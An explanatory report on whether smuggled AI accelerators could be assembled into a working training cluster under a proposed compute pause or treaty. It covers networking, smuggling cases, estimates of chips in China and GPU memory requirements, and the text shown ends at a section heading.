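# Can smuggled AI chips become a working training cluster, and how long would it last? Networking, memory, power and hardware failure

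## The question, and what a training cluster consists of

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, mostly multiplying matrices. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for that work; Nvidia's are called graphics processing units, or GPUs. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful accelerators, but some are smuggled anyway. One GPU would take far too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a training cluster. The cluster also needs servers, a fast network, storage, electricity, cooling, spare parts and people who can repair the machines. A smuggled stockpile may lack any of these, so the number of chips in it is a poor guide to how much training it could do.

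### Why hidden chips matter to a pause

The question has become pressing because several proposals would temporarily halt or slow large-scale AI training by controlling chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out one of them in *d/acc* (2025). He would rather rely on legal liability for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. New industrial-scale chips would contain a component that lets them run only with new signatures each week from three major international bodies. The same signatures would authorise every chip in the world, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured user. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer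 today.

Such a scheme covers only chips built with the component. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes the same gap for chips that would report their location or need a renewable licence, because current hardware lacks these mechanisms and only chips that already have suitable firmware could receive them later. An H100, the Nvidia GPU that developers used for many of the large models of 2023 to 2025, would keep running through the pause if its owner hid it. Hidden chips matter more as the cut in permitted computing power deepens. A stockpile with a thousandth of the world's computing power is negligible today, but after a 99% cut it would equal a tenth of everything still permitted.

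A second proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would also locate existing chips and bring them under inspection, except for sets no larger than 16 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, here in 16-bit arithmetic).

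Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even if new production will soon outnumber them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the world's stock. They add that each side will suspect the other of hiding some. They are right about this, but they assume that hidden chips are working chips. Ten thousand GPUs in crates pose a much smaller risk than the same number in a functioning cluster, and a cluster that breaks down within months poses less risk than one that lasts for years. An inspector who finds that 10,000 chips are missing from the records needs a way to tell these cases apart.

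### Where the two-year horizon comes from

The two-year figure has two grounds. One is the upper end of Buterin's pause, and the other is an argument about how long a single training run is worth continuing. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) sets out that argument for the research organisation Epoch AI. The figure does not come from the MIRI draft, which is expected to stay in force for "potentially decades".

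Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline T. If training starts at time S, the chips bought at that moment run for T − S years. Starting later leaves less time but buys better chips, because the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g_H. The total is therefore proportional to e^(g_H × S) × (T − S). It peaks when T − S = 1/g_H, and a run longer than that loses to one that begins later on newer hardware. With the hardware trend of 2022, 0.281 a year, the limit came to about 3.6 years. Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and their rates add to the first. Writing T now for the length of the run:

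T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_S is the rate of improvement in software and g_I is the growth of investment. Rahman estimates current yearly growth at 1.37 times for hardware, 3 times for software and 3.5 times for spending, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. Epoch AI now leaves out spending, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips during a run, and gets a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2.

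Under a treaty like MIRI's, progress would slow and long training runs would become worthwhile again. The treaty aims to stop progress in hardware and algorithms altogether, but Rahman thought a partial slowdown more realistic. After corresponding with the treaty's drafters, he assumed yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in investment, which makes the longest worthwhile run 740 days. The calculation converts each percentage to a continuous rate by taking the natural logarithm of the growth factor: ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03 = 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493, and 1/0.493 is 2.03 years. Adding the percentages directly gives 0.59 and a limit of 1.7 years.

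More than four fifths of that sum is the software term, so the 740-day limit depends largely on one guess about how well a ban on AI research would hold. If algorithms improved by 25% a year instead of 50%, the limit would rise to 3.2 years. Unlike the developer in the model, the owner of a smuggled stockpile who can't resupply gains only better algorithms by waiting, not better or more chips, so the limit becomes 1/0.405, or about two and a half years. Other pressures, such as the risk of discovery, shorten the run. Rahman points out that this risk accumulates with every month of operation, and calls the long limit generous to the evader. Two years is a reasonable planning horizon, but not a sharp cutoff.

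### One training step through the hardware

A model consists of numbers called parameters or weights, and training changes them a little at each step. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, one step in the main phase of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs processed about 16.8 million tokens, or fragments of text. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.1 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP) per step. Each GPU performed 400 trillion operations a second, so a step took a little over six seconds. The full run, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would need more than 900,000 such steps.

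Each training step begins with data, which storage servers hold as text and the ordinary processors (CPUs) in each GPU server prepare. This load is light once training is under way. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by a company that supplies cluster-management software, describes 63 servers with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Each server copied about 200 GB into its own memory during the first 25 minutes and then read almost nothing from storage. Loading should have taken minutes but at first took more than eight hours, because 60 servers together sent storage a large number of small, scattered requests. Tests on two to four servers had not revealed the problem. The five organisations that jointly ran the cluster had to combine their measurements to find the cause and bring the delay under eight minutes.

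Next, in the forward pass, each GPU runs the text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow. In the backward pass, it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The weights, intermediate results and gradients are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory sealed into the same package as the GPU.

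No single GPU can hold a model of this size, so the GPUs must exchange results while they compute. Meta split individual matrices across the eight GPUs of a server, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU calculates part of a result, and the eight combine their parts before the calculation moves on. This happens throughout the model's 126 layers and needs the cluster's fastest connection, Nvidia's NVLink, which links the GPUs inside a server.

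The model is also too large for one server. Meta spread its layers over 16 servers, each of which passed its output to the next, and 128 such groups worked in parallel on different portions of the text. With eight GPUs per server, the cluster had 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients so that all make the same change to the model. This traffic runs over the cluster network, which consists of network cards in the servers, layers of switches, cables, and optical transceivers, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fibre link. The network uses either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard made for supercomputers. Every group waits for the slowest, so one slow server holds up the entire job, as Lablup observed.

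The GPUs then update the weights. This step needs no additional components, but it uses memory because the method that computes the updates stores running records for every weight.

The cluster also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which a stopped run can resume. Lablup recorded one about every two hours and 13 minutes during the main phase, with a brief dip in GPU activity each time. Checkpoints are written in bursts, and Meta built its storage to handle them. That storage had a capacity of 240 petabytes across 7,500 servers, but a training run alone doesn't necessarily need that much. A checkpoint takes at most 4 GB per GPU, or 66 terabytes for the whole cluster, which Meta's system could write in about half a minute.

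| Stage of the step | Parts it needs | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Lablup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Storage, CPUs, main memory | 240 PB of storage; two CPUs per server | 2 PiB of storage; 2 TiB of main memory per server |
| Compute | GPU and its HBM | H100 with 80 GB | B200 with 192 GB |
| Exchange partial results within a server | NVLink | Eight GPUs per server | Eight GPUs per server, 1.8 TB/s |
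| Exchange results and gradients between servers | Network cards, switches, cables, transceivers | Ethernet, 400 Gbit/s links | InfiniBand, eight 400 Gbit/s ports per server |
| Change the weights | GPU and its HBM | As above | As above |
| Save a checkpoint | Storage and the network that leads to it | Up to 4 GB per GPU | About 20 GB per server, over a separate 200 Gbit/s network |

All the stages share power supplies, cooling, a control network and the software that starts the job on every server together. In Lablup's cluster, the job needed 60 servers and would not start on 59, so the operators kept three spares. An operator can reconfigure a job to use fewer servers, but a cluster does not do this automatically when one drops out.

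### The running example and its ceiling

This report uses the example of a stockpile of 16,384 H100s, in 2,048 servers of eight chips each. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of the same size and chip type, so its published account shows what experts can achieve with this hardware. How many chips smugglers have actually delivered is a separate empirical question.

The peak rate of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic is 990 trillion operations a second. That is the figure behind the treaty's registration limit, which MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives as 15,840 trillion for 16 chips. No training run reaches the peak, because GPUs spend part of every step waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that training does achieve, and Meta reached between 38 and 43%. With 40%, and two years in which nothing breaks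 or stops, the total is

16,384 × 990 × 10^12 per second × 0.40 × 63,072,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about eleven times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and about six times the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Rahman cites as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. The stockpile would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days and match the Llama run in about 68 days. The owner could train one very large model or several smaller ones.

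The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. Meta's engineers reached it by tuning the hardware, the network and the division of the model together, and a clandestine team might not match them. Lablup reports that when the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, went from 16 servers to 60, their training speed dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second until they reworked the software. But a skilled operator could get more out of the same chips than the 16-bit estimate by using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak rate. The Solar Open team used it for part of their calculations.

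On the 16-bit basis, though, 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP is the most the stockpile could deliver. Missing servers, a weak network or too little electricity would lower that total from the first day, and breakdowns would gradually reduce it over the two years.

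## Establish what arrived: loose chips or whole servers

The ceiling of 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP assumes that the stockpile consists of 2,048 complete servers. The same 16,384 GPUs could have crossed the border as single cards or bare modules, and newer GPUs could have come in racks of 72. The parts the owner still has to find depend on the form, so an inspector who has only a chip count first needs to learn how the chips arrived.

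### What comes with each form

Nvidia makes the H100 in two main versions. One is a card for a PCIe slot, the standard expansion slot in an ordinary server. The other, called SXM, is a bare module that fits only on a matching baseboard.

The card is easier to hide and use than the module, because many ordinary servers can host it if they have enough space, power and airflow. But it is worse for training. Nvidia rates it at 756 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 990 trillion for the module, which would lower the stockpile's ceiling to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. Utilisation would probably fall too, because NVLink joins the cards only in pairs. If eight GPUs shared every layer, as Meta's did, much of their traffic would have to go through the PCIe slots. A slot carries 128 GB/s, while an SXM module's NVLink carries 900 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China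 plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

An SXM module can't run without a baseboard, which provides its NVLink connections and up to 700 watts of power. The board used for training holds eight modules and the switch chips that connect each GPU to the other seven. Nvidia normally supplies these boards to server makers with the GPUs already mounted. The owner of loose modules would have to find boards made for their exact generation, most likely in servers whose own GPUs had failed.

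A complete server avoids this problem. It contains processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling as well as GPUs, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a full rack of 72 GPUs, all connected by NVLink. The GPUs are from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. The rack is the most complete form in which the chips could arrive and the hardest to install, because it gives off roughly 120 kilowatts of heat and needs liquid cooling to remove most of it.

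| Form | What comes with it | What the owner must still find |
|---|---|---|
| Single PCIe card | GPU and its HBM | Servers with CPUs, main memory, fans and power supplies; network cards; everything outside the server |
| SXM module | GPU and its HBM | Matching baseboard with NVLink switch chips; heat sinks; the rest of the server; network cards; everything outside the server |
| Complete eight-GPU server | Eight GPUs on their baseboard, CPUs, main memory, power supplies, fans, usually network cards | Switches, transceivers and cables; shared storage; electricity and air cooling for the site; spare parts |
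| Liquid-cooled rack | 72 GPUs, CPUs, main memory, NVLink switches, power supplies, internal cooling plates | A supply of coolant and the plant to chill it; a very strong power feed; switches, transceivers and cables between racks; shared storage; spare parts |

It's worth checking on site whether a server has network cards, because buyers choose them when they order, which is why the server row has the word "usually". A server without them can compute but can't join a large training job.

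### What the known cases moved

In the largest smuggling cases the goods were servers, though news reports tend to speak of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that his company had knowingly taken part.

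The biggest prosecution involves people linked to Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release, the Justice Department alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. It also alleges that the defendants arranged for a shipping firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes for China, and that at least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

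Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the whole $2.5 billion purchase was about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s. That is an average of $31,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. At this price, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 servers, almost exactly the stockpile in the running example, or fewer if most were in the more expensive B200 servers. There is some doubt about the total because an FBI official quoted in the same press release spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with $2.5 billion.

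The case also suggests that inventories can be faked. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. Before a US government inspection that December, a broker and his helpers allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would not have exposed this, so an inspector has to switch the machines on.

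By December 2026 the courts had settled only part of the case. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. His sentencing is set for September 2027. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Steven Chang, a former manager in Taiwan, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two, and no trial has yet tested the $2.5 billion total.

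Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the other large entry in Epoch AI's list, but the evidence is a gap between its imports and its inventory, not a traced shipment. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks with the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI's model rightly allows for anything from none to all of these having gone to China.

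No authority has publicly proved diversion by Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof, and the Justice Department is investigating. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that police were still investigating Megaspeed and six people over servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The police had found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive committed an offence over the declarations. The United States put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026. The stated reason was a risk of diversion, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

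Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 GPUs in Epoch AI's list of cases. Several smaller cases also involve servers. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell GPU, entered China. American authorities arrested a technology executive in California over an alleged $300 million of Nvidia servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

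The form of the chips is less clear in the case of Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, who pleaded guilty to smuggling in late 2025. About $50 million of their H100s and H200s reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips based on the plea agreement. The false shipping papers listed adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The chips may have been loose if "computer servers" was a lie, but they may have been in servers if the papers were false only in omitting the restricted GPUs. The 1,776 chips and the 32 in a shipment that federal agents stopped in Atlanta are both multiples of eight, which is consistent with eight-GPU boards or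 servers but doesn't prove either.

The smaller smuggling cases appear to involve loose GPUs. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in Florida over GPU exports. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, in that case and only six in another involving a college student. Such cases may be more common than the list suggests, because a few cards in a suitcase leave almost none of the purchase orders and freight records that pallets of servers do. But it would take more than 300 cases the size of the Florida one to equal the number of GPUs that Epoch AI attributes to Supermicro and Megaspeed.

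An analyst should therefore presume that a large stockpile arrived as complete servers unless evidence suggests otherwise. The operator would then probably lack things outside the servers, namely switches, transceivers, cables, storage, electricity, cooling and spare parts, as well as technical support, which Nvidia says it refuses to provide for restricted products.

How serious these gaps are depends on the buyer. Tom's Hardware repeats an allegation that the Supermicro servers passed through a Thai company to Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers. Alibaba denies receiving them. A cloud provider that size would already own networks and employ engineers to extend them. Epoch AI also lists a $120 million order, for about 2,400 chips, on behalf of a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. That buyer might have to build everything outside the servers from scratch.

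### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median for physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because a B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s. The smuggled hardware would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which is generally legal. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents using 8-bit arithmetic and the MIRI treaty uses 16-bit, but the ratios for the A100, H100 and B200 are nearly the same either way.

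Epoch AI reached this figure by two methods. One estimates the number of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. The diversions that prosecutors and journalists have alleged for 2024 and 2025 total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that total because some allegations may be false and some goods may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that it assumes has become public.

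A rough reconstruction shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro purchases reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. Using the midpoints of these ranges reduces the total for the listed cases to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and subtracting 20% for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. The true total is then around 600,000 if a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, 1.5 million if only a tenth has, and 190,000 if four fifths has. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole spread.

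Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

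The other method estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers can look for customers fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). It then adds chips that buyers import themselves, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion cases because they are based on specific quantities.

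The two results overlap, but with ranges this wide they almost certainly would. They also share some evidence, because several newspaper investigations describe both the diversion and the resale of the same chips. Earlier estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure into 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's.

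Two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China much lower, at about 25,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Their knowledge probably dates from before 2025, the year in which Epoch AI estimates most of the smuggling took place. This explains only part of the difference, because the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 alone is 66,000 chips.

None of these estimates extends past 2025. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to ship high-end accelerators to the transit countries of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary, as Tom's Hardware explains in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The rule may slow new supply, but it doesn't affect hardware that has already arrived.

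### How much of the stock is in one place

If a single owner held all 466,000 chips, they would fill 28 clusters the size of the running example. Many buyers that reporters have found hold far fewer. One dealer told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, according to Epoch AI. At 250 chips an order, a buyer would need 66 orders to get 16,384 chips.

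Public records show still smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and trade data it could find, so its figures are better evidence of the size of individual purchases than of the whole trade.

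Such lots contain different generations of GPU, which makes them harder to combine than a total in H100-equivalents suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, with A100s making up most of the rest, and that Blackwell GPUs were about half of the total in 2025. These GPUs differ in speed and memory, so in a single training job the faster ones would spend much of their time waiting for the slower ones unless engineers divided the work according to what each could handle.

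Small lots of chips still matter under a strict treaty. A working cluster of 250 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. In two uninterrupted years it would reach 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit but too little to train one of the largest models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about six times as much compute.

The large diversion cases do not show how concentrated the stock is, because they cover the seller's side of the trade. The Supermicro defendants allegedly worked with several brokers who had customers in China, so the servers could be at one site or at hundreds. The running example requires one owner to hold only 3.5% of Epoch AI's median chip count. That is plausible given the size of the alleged shipments in the spring of 2025, though no public evidence places such a stockpile at a particular address.

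The most specific evidence of a large single site is a set of plans. In 2025 Bloomberg examined investment documents, tenders and filings for 39 data centres in the western Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. According to Tom's Hardware, the developers intended to install more than 115,000 H100s and H200s in over 14,000 servers. About 80,500 of these GPUs, five times the running example, were meant for one state-owned site in Yiwu County. Another developer, Nyocor, planned 625 servers with 5,000 H100s and wanted to begin with 250 servers. These plans are for complete servers in large groups, whereas dealers describe small lots.

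It is unknown whether the GPUs ever arrived, as there was no direct proof of delivery. The Decoder notes that the project documents do not explain where the developers would get them. People familiar with American investigations doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000 restricted chips to one country. Epoch AI's later estimate weakens that objection for China as a whole, but Yiwu alone would need about a sixth of the chips in Epoch's median estimate.

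Officials in Xinjiang say the region already has a data centre with 24,000 petaflops of computing power, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion matches the H100's 8-bit rate. If the officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, the equivalent would be about 24,000 H100s. Either number is of the same order of magnitude as the running example, but a total in petaflops doesn't identify the chips or show whether their servers can train a model together.

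## Check memory: how large a model the chips can hold

GPUs can train a model only if its working data fits in their memory. Each H100 in the running example has 80 GB of HBM, so the whole stockpile has about 1.3 petabytes, far more than a large model needs. If the chips were split into isolated groups of 16, each group would have only 1.28 TB. An assessor therefore needs to know how much memory a model takes up during training and how many chips can pool their memory.

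### What fills the memory

Training takes about eight times as much memory as the weights alone. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) derive this in *ZeRO* for the usual method, which combines mixed precision with an optimizer called Adam. In mixed precision, the GPUs do most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and keep 32-bit records (4 bytes each) where small errors would build up. Adam turns the gradients into changes to the weights, using two running averages for every parameter.

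| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | Forward and backward passes |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | Direction and size of the next change |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 | Adds up changes too small for the 16-bit weight to register |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | Smooths out noise between steps |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | Sets a suitable step size for each weight |
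| Total | 16 | |

The 32-bit copy and the two averages make up the optimizer state, which takes 12 of the 16 bytes. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 3 GB of weights but needs at least 24 GB for training. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte count, but it is only a rule of thumb. Meta, for example, added up its gradients in 32-bit precision, which takes 2 more bytes per parameter.

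The 16 bytes per parameter don't include activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on both the model and how much text the GPUs process at once. For GPT-2 with 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at 60 GB, more than twice the 24 GB needed at 16 bytes per parameter. Temporary buffers also take up memory, and some free memory can't be used because it is scattered. In extreme cases, the same researchers saw training fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

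### From bytes to chips

For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is

405 × 10^9 parameters × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 TB

6,480 GB ÷ 80 GB per GPU = 81 H100s

This is a minimum, because it leaves no room for activations. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs, which have 10.2 TB of memory in total.

The figure of 81 also assumes that no GPU stores what another already has. In the simplest form of parallel training, every group of GPUs keeps its own full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. ZeRO, a method proposed by Rajbhandari and colleagues, divides these among the groups. Dividing the optimizer state and gradients cuts the memory needed per GPU to as little as an eighth without adding network traffic. Dividing the weights too makes memory per GPU fall in proportion to the number of GPUs, but raises traffic by half. Meta used a version of this method. With full copies, the optimizer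 state would have taken 38 GB of each GPU's memory, but split across all 16,384 GPUs it takes 0.3 GB.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the stockpile could hold a model of 82 trillion parameters, but its owner could not train one that large in two years. When planning Llama 3.1, Meta's researchers found that the best model size grows roughly with the square root of available compute. Extending their results to the stockpile's ceiling of 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP gives a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters. That model would need 19 TB, the memory of 240 of the 16,384 GPUs, not counting activations.

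Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, have 1,280 GB and can hold 80 billion parameters at most.

### How to fit a larger model, and what it costs

Training in 8-bit precision saves little memory. It reduces the weights and gradients from 4 bytes per parameter to 2, but the optimizer state still takes 12, so the total only falls from 16 to 14. Rahman gives 91 billion parameters as the limit for 16 H100s in 8-bit training, which matches 14 bytes per parameter and leaves almost no memory for activations. Using 8-bit precision doesn't slow training, and it can speed up the arithmetic on an H100, but engineers have to guard against rounding errors. Compressing the optimizer state would save more memory, but it could make the model learn less well.

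Recomputation saves memory but takes more time. The GPUs discard most activations and calculate them again during the backward pass, which would reduce GPT-2's activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB. Since the forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter per token, repeating it adds a third to the arithmetic. If the owner of the stockpile had to do this throughout, the two-year ceiling would drop from 4.1 × 10^26 to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta avoided recomputation when training on ordinary passages of 8,000 tokens, because it had enough GPUs to divide the model finely and freed memory as soon as it could. Engineers call this activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to the checkpoints that a cluster saves to storage.

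A third option is to move the optimizer state out of the GPUs. According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), ZeRO-Offload moves data and calculations to the server's CPUs, and ZeRO-Infinity also uses solid-state drives. If the GPUs kept only the 16-bit weights and gradients, at 4 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s could hold up to 320 billion parameters. The optimizer state, at 12 bytes per parameter, would take 3.8 TB, nearly all the main memory of two servers with 2 TB each.

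How much this slows training is uncertain. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an early system that spent up to half its training time moving data between GPUs and CPUs, but a system that moves the data only once per step would probably spend a smaller share. In the 320-billion-parameter example, each GPU would send 40 GB of gradients and receive 40 GB of weights. An H100's slot carries 64 GB/s in each direction, so each transfer would take less than a second, whereas 16 H100s would take about 20 minutes to compute a step of four million tokens. The CPUs would also need time to update the weights.

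Offloading doesn't add computing power, though. In two years, those 16 GPUs could train a model of that size on about 210 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter, while Meta used almost 40 per parameter. A small group would therefore gain little from offloading if it trained a model from scratch, but it could use offloading to adapt a large model that somebody else had trained.

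### Mixture-of-experts models need more memory for the same compute

The calculations so far apply to dense models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many separate networks, called experts, and only a few process each token. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* that this design greatly reduces computation while keeping the model's capacity high.

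The GPUs still have to store every expert, because the next token may need a different one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would need 10.7 TB of memory, or 134 H100s. A dense model with 37 billion parameters needs about the same arithmetic per token but would fit on eight.

An assessor who knows only a training run's compute can therefore badly misjudge how much memory it needs. Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's, yet at 16 bytes per parameter it needs about 1.7 times as much memory. Using more memory to save compute suits the owner of a large cluster, who has memory to spare, much better than the owner of a few servers.

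### Count HBM, server memory and storage separately

An owner cannot add HBM to a GPU, so anyone who needs more has to find more GPUs or ones with more memory, such as the H200 with 141 GB. Inspectors can work out the total HBM from the number of chips of each type. The total should not include server memory, because GPUs can reach it only through much slower connections.

Server memory comes in plug-in modules that a technician can add or replace. A server with 2 TB might have 32 modules of 64 GB, so 2,048 such servers would contain 65,536. Training that keeps everything in HBM can run with less server memory. Lablup's servers each copied about 200 GB of data into memory, so 512 GB might be enough for similar work. The full 2 TB matters more if the owner wants to offload the optimizer state.

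Storage holds the training text and the checkpoints. A checkpoint needs only 12 bytes per parameter, because it can leave out activations, gradients and the 16-bit weights, which can be recreated from the 32-bit copy. Lablup's measurements for Solar Open, which has 102 billion parameters, fit this. Each of 60 servers saved about 20 GB, for a total of 1.2 TB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, one checkpoint would be 4.9 TB. Ten checkpoints plus 15.6 trillion tokens of text at 4 bytes each would take about 111 TB. That fits on 29 drives of 3.84 TB, though saving each checkpoint to so few drives would take longer than it took Meta.

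### What the 2026 memory shortage changes

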